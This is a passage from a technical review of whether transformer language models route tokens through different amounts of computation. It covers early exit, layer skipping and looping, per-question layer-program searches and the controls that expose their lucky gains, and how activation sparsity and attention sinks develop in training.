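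Wei and colleagues describe these savings as an upper bound, which is true only for exits based on logit similarity. An oracle like the one in CALM, which exits when the top token matches the full model's, reproduces the full model's text exactly and can save more. In the dense models that Hu measured, the layers above the average settling layer held at least 7 per cent of the parameters. Wei and colleagues' oracle skipped less than a tenth of that share in Qwen3-8B, one of the models Hu measured. The prompts were different, but a gap that large probably comes from the exit rule.

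Cosine similarity is a poor test for early exit because it compares the directions of two logit vectors, while the output depends on the differences between logits. The vectors (8, 7.9, 1) and (7.9, 8, 1) have a cosine above 0.999 but different top tokens. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (20, 10, 0) have a cosine of exactly 1, yet the first gives the top token a probability of 0.67 and the second gives it almost 1. A threshold high enough to prevent wrong exits will also keep many tokens in the network after their top prediction has settled.

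### Which models allow earlier exits

Wei and colleagues conclude that early exit works less well in newer models. The Llama scores support this, falling from 0.52 for Llama 2 7B to 0.46 for Llama 3 8B and 0.44 for the Llama 3.3 model they tested. But the Qwen scores rise, from 0.36 for Qwen2-7B to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.51 for Qwen3-8B. The oracle savings are stronger evidence of a decline, since they are close to zero in every newer model except gpt-oss-20B.

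Larger models in the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Llama 4 families mostly scored higher than smaller ones, and Wei and colleagues think dense models above 20 billion parameters are the most promising. But they did not run the oracle on large dense models, and the late settling that Yang and colleagues found in Llama 2 70B is a reason to doubt that they are.

The evidence on how architecture affects early exit is thin. Wei and colleagues report that dense transformers suit early exit better than mixtures of experts or state space models (which carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention), even though the highest score they report is for gpt-oss-20B, a mixture of experts. They base the comparison mainly on one model of each kind.

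Further training seems to delay the final prediction. In Qwen3-4B, the logits came to resemble the final ones at a later layer in the instruction-tuned version than in the base version. In Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less like the last layer as pretraining went on. Each is a single comparison, but both are consistent with Elhoushi and colleagues' explanation for Llama 3.

Qwen3-8B's similarity curves had much the same shape on general knowledge, graduate-level science, arithmetic and programming tasks. Hidden-state similarity also varied little between inputs in almost all of the models. Hu found more variation with settling depth. The share of parameters above the average settling layer differed by a factor of up to 1.8 between prompts on different subjects.

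### Why gpt-oss-20B scores well but settles late

gpt-oss-20B settled later under the logit lens than any other model Hu tested, yet it has the highest adaptability score. Wei and colleagues found that its logits resemble the final ones from early on, while its ten most likely tokens keep changing. They infer that the model fixes the overall distribution early and then makes small adjustments among tokens with similar probabilities. A tiny change can swap two tokens with nearly equal logits, which resets the settling depth but hardly affects the cosine similarity to the final logits.

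That explanation is plausible, but a high cosine similarity doesn't show that the probabilities settled early. The model has about 201,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and nearly all of them have negligible probability at any step. Their logits can dominate the cosine while contributing almost nothing to the prediction. Total variation distance between the two distributions would be a better test.

By either method, most tokens use nearly the whole network, so the practical results conflict much less than the two measures do. The oracle's 7.26 per cent saving on MMLU amounts to 1.7 of the model's 24 layers. Hu's median settling depth of 0.87 leaves about three layers after the top token settles.

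### What small savings imply about implicit routing

Small savings from early exit are good evidence against one kind of implicit routing, in which an unmodified model finishes easy tokens early and leaves the result ready for the output matrix. They are much weaker evidence about how much computation a token needs, because the output matrix may be unable to decode an early state that the tuned lens could. The improvement from LayerSkip suggests that this is common.

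Early-exit tests also can't detect when a token needs only part of each layer. A token that needed only 5 per cent of the neurons in each of 32 layers would still have to pass through all 32.

The test also can't skip some of the remaining layers and keep others. If a token needed only layers 1 to 12 and layer 30, every exit before layer 30 would fail, and the token would seem to need almost the full depth.

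## Testing which layers can be skipped or repeated

*Layer skipping* avoids this limitation of early exit, because it can omit layers 13 to 29 and still run layer 30. Residual connections make this possible because each layer only adds to the stream, so the layer after a gap still receives a vector of the right size that contains everything the layers before the gap added. Without these connections, each layer would replace the previous layer's output, and the layer after a gap would receive an input unlike any it saw in training.

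Belrose and colleagues note that image networks tolerate losing layers if they have residual connections but not otherwise. When they deleted single layers from transformers, only removing the first did serious damage, and removing any other barely raised perplexity. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust.

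These experiments show that layers are redundant, but not that the redundancy depends on the input. If the model can answer both question A and question B without layer 7, deleting that layer permanently gives a smaller model with no routing. If the model can skip only layer 7 for A and only layer 9 for B, no layer can be deleted permanently, but the model can still skip one for each question. Only the second case is conditional computation, and detecting it requires comparing the best choice of layers for each input with the best fixed choice of the same size, as with early exit.

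Removing a fixed set of layers affects some tasks more than others. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that removing any number of deep layers lowered scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag. MMLU scores were less affected, and the pattern was similar when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. GSM8K's sensitivity therefore probably doesn't come from its long answers, and the deeper layers may matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts. If so, the importance of those layers would depend on the input, but the tasks may also differ in how well their scores measure the damage.

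### How much each layer adds

Dotzel, Akhauri and colleagues (2024), in *Radial Networks*, measured how much each attention and MLP block adds for each token. If x is the stream before a block and R(x) is the vector the block adds, then the *residual ratio* is

r = ‖R(x)‖ / ‖x‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A block that adds a vector of length 2 to a stream of length 100 has a ratio of 2 per cent.

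In the OPT family, the median ratio fell from 20 per cent in the 125-million-parameter model to 5.9 per cent in the 66-billion-parameter one. This may partly reflect depth, since larger models usually have more blocks and each could therefore add less. But the ratio also fell between OPT-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, which have the same number of layers.

Dotzel and colleagues then simulated an oracle that skips a block whenever its ratio is below 5 per cent. In OPT-13B, most tokens kept between 40 and 70 of the 80 blocks. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether early or late blocks contribute more, but most of the skipped blocks in its OPT-13B example were early ones, which early exit can never skip. (Dotzel and colleagues propose a trained router to choose each token's next layer.)

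The range from 40 to 70 is good evidence that tokens differ in how many blocks add a sizeable amount, but weaker evidence about how many blocks their predictions need, because the simulation counted skips and did not measure the accuracy of the shortened network. Small additions can accumulate. If a token skips 25 blocks with a ratio of 4 per cent each, and the stream's length stays about the same, the missing part is 20 per cent of that length when the additions are at right angles to each other, and 100 per cent when they all point the same way. A single small addition can also decide the prediction, as with the edges of a trace.

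### Self-repair can make a used layer look idle

Ablation measures the effect on the output directly, but a small effect does not prove that the intact model wasn't using the layer. Later parts of the network may change their own output in a way that makes up for the loss, which researchers call *self-repair*. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of the right token, and the layers after it add 1.5 more than usual when it is missing. Then

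fall in the logit = direct contribution − compensation = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5.

Judging by the fall alone, the layer seems to contribute a quarter of what it really does.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this pattern in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, so it does not require training with parts missing. They also found late MLP layers that normally suppress the most likely token, and such a layer could compensate by suppressing it less.

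Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several model families, on text from the full training distribution. They identified two mechanisms. First, a sparse set of neurons normally erases part of what a head wrote, and erases less when the head is missing. Second, the final normalization step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, which can change when a head is removed. If the stream is (6, 8), its length is 10 and the first number becomes 0.6. Removing a head that supplied (3, 0) leaves (3, 8), with a length of 8.54, so the first number becomes 0.35 rather than the 0.30 it would have been if the divisor had stayed at 10.

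Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated component, was usually incomplete. Its strength varied widely between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. This is a problem for claims of implicit routing, because a head or layer could do the same work on two prompts but seem idle on the one where later layers compensate. Holding the later layers at their original outputs during the ablation would isolate the component's direct contribution. Ablating a layer together with its likely backups would show whether the model can do without all of them. Whether a layer is idle or replaceable matters less for making a model faster, since a layer can still be removed if the rest of the network can replace it.

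### Searching for a different path for each question

*Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes a search for a separate path through a model's layers for each question. The paper calls any sequence of the model's existing layers a *program*. In a model with layers 0 to 3, the standard program is (0, 1, 2, 3). The program (0, 2, 3) skips layer 1, and (0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3) runs layers 1 and 2 twice. A program is *valid* for a question if it leads to the correct answer.

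Every token in a question and its answer goes through the same program. This avoids the missing KV cache entries that early exit causes, but the search then can't show whether tokens within one answer need different layers.

There are far too many programs to try them all, so Li and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates its trials on promising branches. The search starts from the standard program and edits it by skipping or repeating up to four consecutive layers at a time. It runs the model with the edited program and records 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. To choose which branch to extend, it looks for the highest value of

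R/v + c·√(ln V / v) − λ·|π|/D,

where R is the number of successes in the branch, v the number of trials in it, V the number of trials overall, |π| the number of layers the program runs and D the number in the model. The constants c and λ set the weight on neglected branches and on short programs. With λ = 5 and 36 layers, removing one layer counts as much as raising the success rate by 14 percentage points.

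The test questions came from DART-Math, a set of mathematics problems with five difficulty levels. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the search found a valid program in the three dense models. A fourth model, a mixture of experts, showed the same ordering.

| Model | Level | Standard program | Skipping only | Repeating only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Easiest | 37.7 | 45.3 | 55.0 | 85.0 |
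| Llama 3.2 3B | Hardest | 25.8 | 30.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Easiest | 26.9 | 47.6 | 60.9 | 87.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Hardest | 1.3 | 11.6 | 16.9 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Easiest | 42.3 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Hardest | 8.6 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 44.2 |

The search found a shorter valid program for 71.9 per cent of the questions that the standard program solved, and for 34.0 per cent of those it got wrong. In most of the models, harder questions needed skips or repeats more often. The edits were mostly simple, as 57.7 per cent of segments contained a single layer and few were repeated more than once.

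The search is an oracle because it checks every attempt against the correct answer. To choose programs without the answer, Li and colleagues trained a predictor with about 2.1 million parameters on the valid programs that the search had found. A separate, frozen embedding model encodes the question, and the predictor divides the layers into segments of at most four and marks each segment "skip", "keep" or "repeat".

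On Llama 3.2 3B, the predictor's first choice raised average accuracy over the five levels from about 33 to 35 per cent. When one correct answer in five attempts was enough, its top five programs solved 51.2 per cent of questions, compared with 43.8 per cent for five sampled answers from the unmodified model. Some gains were much larger, such as Qwen 2.5 3B's rise from 17.7 to 46.1 per cent on the easiest questions with a single attempt. A predictor trained only on mathematics also helped on several other subjects.

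Li and colleagues timed the predictor on the mixture of experts, where it saved little computation. Its programs ran an average of 23.3 of the 24 layers on the easiest questions and 23.76 on the hardest. Running time on the easiest questions still fell by 17 per cent, far more than skipping an average of 0.7 layers would explain.

### Whether a better path is a hidden route

Li and colleagues interpret the search results as evidence that a model contains many valid computations besides its standard one. The 71.9 per cent is mainly evidence of redundancy, because a shorter valid program is unsurprising for questions that the standard program already solves. A program counts as shorter if it omits just one layer, and Belrose and colleagues found that deleting almost any single layer hardly changes a model's predictions.

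Programs that correct a wrong answer would be more interesting, but many of them may be lucky. Suppose every edited program has a 5 per cent chance of giving the right answer to a question, whatever the question is, and the programs succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of 50 programs is right is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The search would then appear to solve 92 per cent of questions with programs that are no better than chance. Real programs are not independent, since similar edits often give the same answer. If the 50 programs formed ten groups whose members always gave the same answer, the figure would fall to 40 per cent. Even so, a high success rate for the search is hard to interpret without an estimate of how often it would succeed by luck.

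*Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025), an earlier version of the work, looks strongly affected by this problem. Li, Li and Zhou ran the search on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an easy part and a harder one. Before the search, four dense Llama models scored from 27.8 to 76.0 per cent on the easy part and from 20.8 to 69.0 per cent on the harder part. After it, all four scored exactly 95.8 per cent on the easy part and 98.2 per cent on the harder part. If the search were uncovering abilities specific to each model, better models should have scored higher, and scores should have remained lower on the harder part. Ten independent random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94 per cent of the time.

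Several controls can separate luck from a hidden route:

- *Sampled answers:* Give the unmodified model as many attempts as the search had and accept any correct one.
- *Random changes:* Try an equal number of random programs, or add random noise to the stream.
- *A fixed program:* Choose one program on other questions and apply it to every test question. If this works as well as choosing separately for each question, the gain doesn't depend on the input.
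- *A changed question:* Find a program on one version of a question and test it on another with the same content.

### What happened under these controls

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated the search on six models and applied versions of most of these controls. They confirmed that skipping and repeating together solve more questions than either does alone. In five of the six models, most solved questions also had a valid program shorter than the standard one.

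Their most decisive test used Qwen3-8B and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose questions mostly have ten options. They found a valid edited program for each question, shuffled the answer options, and ran the same program again.

| Program | Accuracy in original order (%) | Accuracy after shuffling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on all questions | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| Edited, on questions the standard program solved | 96.8 | 36.6 |
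| Edited, on questions the standard program got wrong | 94.2 | 17.7 |

The programs that corrected errors had mostly matched the position of the right answer, not its content. After the answer options were shuffled, the standard program got 21.3 per cent of its original errors right, while the programs that had seemed to fix those errors got 17.7 per cent right. A predictor trained on these programs offered the same five for every question, and three of them gave nearly the same letter each time. Its five attempts solved 62.5 per cent of questions, compared with 62.8 per cent for the standard program plus the fixed answers A, B, C and D.

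The results are more mixed for mathematics, where answers are harder to guess. Westerhoff and colleagues ranked programs by how many training questions they solved, then ran the best five on every test question. At least one of the five was right on 43 per cent of questions, compared with 37 per cent for five sampled answers. Running the best 100 raised the figure to 71 per cent, while a single standard run solved 28 per cent. So editing layers produces more useful variety than sampling, at least over five attempts. But this is poor evidence that each question has its own route, because the study used the same list of programs for every question and only the answer key determined which attempt counted.

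The corrections were also fragile. When a program with several edits fixed an error, undoing one edit broke the correction 45 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Programs that succeeded by luck would behave this way, although a real route might also need all of its edits. Wrong answers close to the right one were about 1.5 times as likely to be correctable as unrelated ones, which suggests that many programs adjust an existing answer rather than add new reasoning.

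Much of the predictor's gain came from correcting the format of the answers. The original prompt asked for the answer in a box and used the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder. Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder in 44 per cent of its responses, and Qwen 2.5 3B almost always reached the 50-token limit without writing a box. Westerhoff and colleagues found that, with this prompt, the predictor helped only these two models, and only by fixing these failures. A single fixed program helped them more than the predictor did. When the prompt included a solved example ("What is 1+1?"), the failures nearly disappeared in both models, and neither the predictor nor a fixed program gave any further gain.

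When they used their own search and this improved prompt, the predictor's first choice was the standard program for every question in all six models. Neither their predictor nor their prompts matched the original scores for Llama 3.2 3B and the mixture of experts, so they could not explain every published number. But they found no case where the predictor learned to pick a better program for each question.

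A fixed program did help Qwen3-32B even with the improved prompt, again because of the token limit. On the second-hardest level, it raised accuracy from 16.6 to 33.5 per cent by making the model answer before the cutoff. Letting the unmodified model write up to 1,024 tokens raised accuracy to 70.6 per cent.

### Where the layers tolerate skipping and repeating

Before searching for separate programs, Westerhoff and colleagues skipped or repeated every run of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B, making the same change for all questions in six subjects of MMLU-Pro. They found boundaries at layers 6 and 25 of the model's 36. Skipping or repeating a run that crossed layer 6 made accuracy collapse. Skipping layers beyond layer 25 did little harm. Repeating a run in the middle, around layers 18 to 22, slightly improved accuracy.

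The same boundaries appeared when they compared the next-token distributions read from each layer's state. The distributions were similar within each stretch and different across a boundary. This is one model on one benchmark, but in the mathematics experiments the programs for all six models also almost never skipped the earliest layers. In patterns like these, layers at different depths do different work, and the division is largely the same for every input, so the patterns are evidence of structure in the network but not of routing.

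Any gain from repeating layers should also be compared with the gain from using the extra computation in other ways. If a model has N layers and repeats m of them, each token takes about (N + m)/N times as much computation, so repeating 9 of 36 layers takes about 1.25 times as much as a standard pass. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, propose two tests. A model with a loop should beat the same model given the same training but no loop, and it should beat the best use of the same amount of computation without a loop, such as a longer answer.

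The table gives results for the first test. The Qwen3-8B loop involved no training, while the Qwen3.5 models learned their loops during short fine-tuning. The Qwen3.5 scores are averages over GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Model and benchmark | Without loop (%) | With loop (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 89.4 | 91.4 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 76.0 | 76.6 | 0.74 |
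| Qwen3.5-0.8B, average | 44.2 | 48.3 | < 0.001 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, average | 82.7 | 82.3 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, average | 86.5 | 85.9 | 0.21 |

Only the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, clearly benefited from the loop, and part of its gain came from finishing answers that would otherwise have run until the token limit. A simple rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the limit raised its score from 44 to 54 per cent without a loop, more than the loop achieved alone. When both versions used the rule and the same amount of computation, the looped version still scored higher, at 57.3 per cent compared with 54.8 per cent.

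The larger models didn't gain from looping, and this isn't because the benchmarks were too easy. After longer fine-tuning, the 9-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion-parameter model by more than 12 points on AIME competition problems, while adding a loop to the 4-billion-parameter model changed its score by at most half a point.

These loops repeat the same layers for every token, so they can't rule out a benefit from repeating different layers for different inputs, but they do show why the search results need the same controls. Li and colleagues allowed programs that run more layers than the standard pass, and accuracy rose with the number of layers run. Comparing those programs with a single standard pass gives the edited model more attempts and more computation per attempt.

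## How uneven computation arises in training

The design of a dense transformer doesn't require its neurons to stay inactive or its attention heads to switch off, so these patterns must develop during training. Researchers can find out when a pattern appears by applying the same measurement to successive *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. To find out why it appears, they train the model again with different data, labels, activation functions or optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes) and check whether the pattern still develops.

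### From half of the neurons to a few per cent

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li and colleagues tracked the share of nonzero activations in T5-Base during training. The share starts at about 50 per cent because random weights produce about as many positive sums as negative ones. It falls early in training and then stays fairly level, ending at 2.7 per cent.

Li and colleagues saw the cause of the fall more directly in BERT, another text model. The sums entering its activation function were centred on zero at the start of training, but their average soon became negative. The same shift occurred with GELU and sigmoid activations, so it doesn't depend on ReLU's exact zeros. With tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1, the sums had a different distribution, no sparsity developed, and accuracy was worse. Sparsity also didn't develop in the blocks that mix information between image patches in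 MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention. More than half of those blocks' activations were nonzero after training, perhaps because the blocks are narrow.

Sparsity may arise because the training data have a simple structure that a few neurons can represent. Li and colleagues tested this by retraining the image classifier ViT on data with less and less structure.

| Training data | Explanation tested | Result |
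|---|---|---|
| Real images, all labels random | Sparsity comes from meaningful labels | Early layers sparser and later layers denser than normal, all below 10% nonzero |
| Images of random pixels | Sparsity comes from structure in natural images | First four layers sparser and last few denser, all below 10% |
| Random images and labels, never repeated | Sparsity comes from having spare capacity to fit the data | First four layers sparser, next four at about 10–20% |

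None of the three explanations is sufficient, since every version ended far below 50 per cent. The data still matter, because each change altered how sparsity was distributed across the layers. Replacing up to 70 per cent of the labels made the model sparser. These experiments used images, and random data could affect a language model differently.

### Why the first steps push activations down

If sparsity appears on random data, its cause probably lies in the training process. Li and colleagues give a partial explanation based on the gradient at the start of training. Let a network's last layer output the sum of aⱼvⱼ, where aⱼ is the activation of neuron j and vⱼ its output vector, and let the loss be half the squared distance from the target y. For a neuron i that is firing, the gradient of the loss with respect to its activation is

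vᵢ · (Σ aⱼvⱼ − y) = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σ aⱼ(vᵢ · vⱼ) − vᵢ · y,

where the sum on the right leaves out neuron i. At the start the output vectors are random and unrelated to each other or to the target, so the last two terms average zero. The first term is always positive. Training moves against the gradient, so on average it lowers the activation.

Suppose a single neuron has an activation of 2, the target is 3, and the output weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1. With a weight of 1, the output is 2 and the gradient is −1, so training raises the activation. With a weight of −1, the output is −2 and the gradient is 5, so training lowers the activation five times as strongly. The average gradient is 2, so on average training lowers the activation. A contribution in a random direction is more likely to hurt than help, and shrinking it is the quickest way to improve the output.

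Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Both results cover only the last layer at the first training step, because after that step the output vectors depend on the targets. The argument explains why activations shrink, but it is weaker at explaining why they reach zero, since the average push in the equation fades as aᵢ gets smaller. A neuron's sum can still fall below zero because all inputs share the same weights. A step that lowers the sum on inputs where the neuron fires strongly may also lower it on inputs where the neuron barely fires. Once the sum is negative on an input, ReLU passes back no gradient from that input to raise it again.

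### Noise and flat minima

An explanation of why neurons stay silent for the rest of training has to hold beyond the first step. Two theories start from the noise in training steps, which arises because training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples.

In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a large step size, which makes the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, so that the loss stops falling for a time. They conjecture that the noise in this phase reduces the sensitivity of the network's output to its weights wherever the data don't require that sensitivity. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, an input can affect a neuron's incoming weights only if the neuron fires on it, so the noise would favour neurons that fire on fewer inputs. The supporting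 theory covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input number has its own pair of weights.

They tested the idea on DenseNet image classifiers. Near the output, 50 to 60 per cent of features were typically active after training with small steps, compared with 10 to 20 per cent with large ones. Keeping the step size large for longer gave sparser features. However, their measure counts neurons as one feature if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.95, so some of the drop may come from neurons becoming duplicates rather than inactive. Small steps also left the early and middle layers close to their random starting weights, so the comparison partly reflects how little feature learning took place in those networks.

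Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, begin with the tendency of noisy training to end in a *flat minimum*, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Their argument has four steps:

1. A small change to an early layer's weights changes the inputs to later layers.
2. At a flat minimum this barely affects the loss, so the later layers must be insensitive to small changes in their inputs.
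3. A change passes through a neuron in proportion to the slope of its activation function. ReLU's slope is 1 for a firing neuron and 0 for a silent one, so silent neurons block the change.
4. Smaller weights would also reduce sensitivity, but weights tend to grow during training. That leaves silent neurons as the main way to achieve it.

In this theory, the slope of the activation function matters more than its value. If the function were flat at some value other than zero, neurons' outputs should gather near that value and the activations should be dense. Peng and colleagues report producing dense activations this way. The same may happen with tanh, which flattens as its output approaches −1 or 1, although Li and colleagues' results don't settle whether it does.

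One of Li and colleagues' experiments supports the link between sparsity and insensitivity. They trained a ViT that kept only the 128 largest activations in each MLP block. Its accuracy stayed at about 74.8 per cent on clean images and rose from 39.5 to 42.3 per cent on images with Gaussian noise. This shows that sparsity can make a network more robust, but Peng and colleagues' explanation depends on the reverse, that pressure towards robustness makes a network sparse. For transformers, their theorem also assumes that training includes random disturbances such as dropout. Li and colleagues' T5 used dropout, but not every language model does.

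The gradient argument fits the early fall in T5, and the two noise-based theories could explain why the share then stays low. Those two theories overlap, because large steps are also thought to lead to flatter minima. Both are harder to apply to language models, which are usually trained with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Peng and colleagues note that Adam escapes sharp minima more slowly than SGD.

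### The activation function can reverse the trend

More training doesn't make every model sparser. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) trained gated models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters with either ReLU or SiLU and measured their sparsity at successive checkpoints. In each layer, they left out the neurons with the shortest output vectors until the length of the omitted part reached a set fraction of the length of the layer's output. They used the same fraction for every layer and raised it until perplexity was 1 per cent higher than in the intact model. Unlike top-p, this rule accounts for the length of each neuron's output vector.

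If D is the amount of training data, the share of active neurons followed the curves

- ReLU: A(D) = A₀ + exp(b − cD^α), which falls towards A₀
- SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c/D^α, which rises towards A₀

with separate constants for each model. The ReLU models therefore became sparser with more data and the SiLU models became denser, although their benchmark scores were similar. A ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters, trained on almost 800 billion tokens, followed the same falling curve to about 6.5 per cent.

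The T5 curve is a poor guide to how most current language models develop, because they use SiLU or something close to it. Part of the rise may come from how sparsity is measured. A barely trained model predicts badly with or without most of its neurons, so many can be removed before perplexity rises by 1 per cent. As the model improves, removing neurons harms its predictions more. The ReLU models became sparser despite this effect.

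Luo and colleagues also found that sparsity settled much later than the loss, which seems to conflict with the finding that sparsity levelled off early in T5. The results may differ because of how sparsity was measured or how long the models were trained. At their usual settings, Li and colleagues trained their T5 models on about 13 billion tokens, a small fraction of the number used to train the 2.4-billion-parameter model.

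For models of similar proportions, the final share A₀ hardly depended on size. Between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, it rose by 1.7 percentage points with ReLU and fell by 2.7 with SiLU. Shape mattered more, as deeper and narrower ReLU models were sparser up to a point. Li and colleagues also found that deeper T5 models are sparser, so some apparent effects of size may be due to shape.

Smaller models approached their final share of active neurons faster. Luo and colleagues suggest this is because neurons gradually take on particular functions, and a larger layer has vastly more ways to assign neurons to functions. That is a plausible guess, but their curves measure how many neurons are active, not what the neurons do.

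### How sinks and small values reinforce each other

An attention head with nothing useful to add can put its attention weight on a sink, but this keeps its output small only if the sink's value vector is small. Guo and colleagues argue that heavy attention to the sink and its small value vector develop together because each reinforces the other.

Suppose the rest of the model already predicts the next token well, so anything the head adds is an error. If the sink's value is harmless, moving attention to the sink reduces the error, so training raises the sink's score. Once most tokens attend to the sink, its value enters nearly every prediction. Training then removes whatever part of the value changes those predictions, so attending to the sink adds even less error.

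The score grows more and more slowly. If the sink scores α and each of M other tokens scores 0, the other tokens receive M/(e^α + M) of the attention, or about M·e^(−α) when α is large. The excess loss is roughly proportional to the square of this share, so its gradient is proportional to e^(−2α). With a constant k,

dα/dt = k·e^(−2α), which gives α ≈ ½ ln t + constant.

Raising the score by 1 therefore multiplies the total training time by e², or about 7.4. Guo and colleagues prove this growth for a simplified model whose sink has a fixed, harmless value. They also prove that if the score is large and fixed instead, the value shrinks towards a vector that adds the same number to every logit, which has no effect after the softmax. With the toy task's vocabulary of 64 tokens, that vector is about an eighth as long as the random initial value vector.

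The theorem doesn't fully explain why strong sinks form, since the simplified model can also be stable without one. Experiments help explain them. In the one-layer transformer trained on the copying task, the loss came close to its minimum within 1,000 steps, but the sink's score kept rising until about step 100,000. With ReLU attention instead of softmax, the score didn't rise and the value didn't shrink. In three-layer models, replacing Adam with SGD removed the very long residual-stream vectors that usually accompany sinks, but not the sinks themselves. Softmax therefore seems to cause the sinks, while the long vectors also depend on the optimizer.

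Guo and colleagues looked for the same process in OLMo-7B, a language model with public checkpoints. They tested checkpoints every 500 steps up to step 10,000 and at wider intervals up to step 449,000, always with the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, the first token and the full stop soon received more than 90 per cent of the attention, averaged over the heads. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, their value vectors became much smaller than those of other tokens, while the first token's score continued to rise.

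This timing fits mutual reinforcement but doesn't establish it. Much of the attention seems to have moved to the sinks before their values shrank, so the later change is mainly in the scores. Guo and colleagues call the evidence for logarithmic growth in OLMo inconclusive. One short prompt can't show how a head learns to be active on some texts and dormant on others. That would require following the same head on at least two kinds of text, such as the code and prose Guo and colleagues used for Llama 2-7B.

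### A race between paths

Silent neurons and sinks explain how parts of a network come to do little, but not why different inputs come to use different parts. One theory treats this as a race between paths through the network.

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses *gated deep linear networks*, which consist of linear layers joined by gates that are open or closed for each input. The researchers specify the gates in advance, so training changes only the weights. Each path through the network learns like a linear network trained only on the inputs for which the path is open. Other things being equal, a path that is open on more of the data learns faster. The analysis is relevant to ordinary networks because a ReLU neuron also has a gate, which multiplies its summed input by 1 or 0.

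A small example shows the race. Three-quarters of the inputs are prose and one-quarter are code. A shared path of strength s is open on everything, and a code path of strength r is open only on code. Each path has two weights, equal at the start, and its strength is their product. The correct total strength is 1 on prose and c on code. With time in units set by the learning rate, gradient descent gives

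- ds/dt = 2s · [¾(1 − s) + ¼(c − s − r)]
- dr/dt = 2r · ¼(c − s − r)

Let both strengths start at 0.001. If c is 1, prose and code need the same computation. The shared path at first grows at four times the rate of the code path, and it reaches half strength at about t = 3.5. By then little error remains for the code path to correct, and the code path's strength never exceeds 0.006.

If c is 2, code needs more than prose does. The shared path first moves toward 1.25, the average of the two targets, which is too strong for prose and too weak for code. The remaining error on code slowly strengthens the code path, which reaches half its final strength at about t = 14. As the code path grows, the shared path falls back to 1. The network ends with a shared path that handles what prose and code have in common and a specialized path that adds the extra that code needs.

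Saxe and colleagues found the same bias towards shared paths in larger networks that had to connect several kinds of input to several kinds of output. Once the training data covered about 40 per cent of the possible combinations, shared paths reliably learned faster than separate ones, and the networks could handle combinations absent from training. This happened only when the initial weights were small; with large initial weights, the networks learned the trained combinations without developing a shared representation.

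An ordinary ReLU network also has to learn its gates. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) compared ReLU networks with gated networks that had different sets of gates. In one task, a network could separate four points with a straight boundary, using two paths, or with a curved one, using a path for each point. The ReLU network closely matched whichever gated network learned faster. It switched to the four-path solution when each point was less than √(2/3) (about 0.82) from the straight boundary, even though a straight boundary would still have worked.

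Jarvis and colleagues then trained a ReLU network to list the properties of objects in three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context and others applied in only one. The trained network behaved as if it had a shared path and three others that were each open in two contexts, whereas an engineer designing a mixture of experts for this task might use one shared expert and one for each context. A path open in two contexts is trained on twice as much data as a path open in one, so it learns faster. It also produces some wrong properties, which the other paths learn to cancel. Adding contexts or hidden layers increased this sharing.

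If large models learn in a similar way, their specialized parts may not match the categories a researcher would choose. Removing one of the three paths would damage two contexts, and a researcher looking for a part that serves only one context would not find one. This resembles Li and Subramani's finding that mostly the same blocks mattered for every task. The theory has not been shown to explain that result, since the theory's networks are small and have no attention.

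### Experiments that reward specialization

Two studies from 2026 trained networks with an explicit incentive to develop specialized parts. Their results show what training can produce with that incentive, but they don't show what it produces by default.

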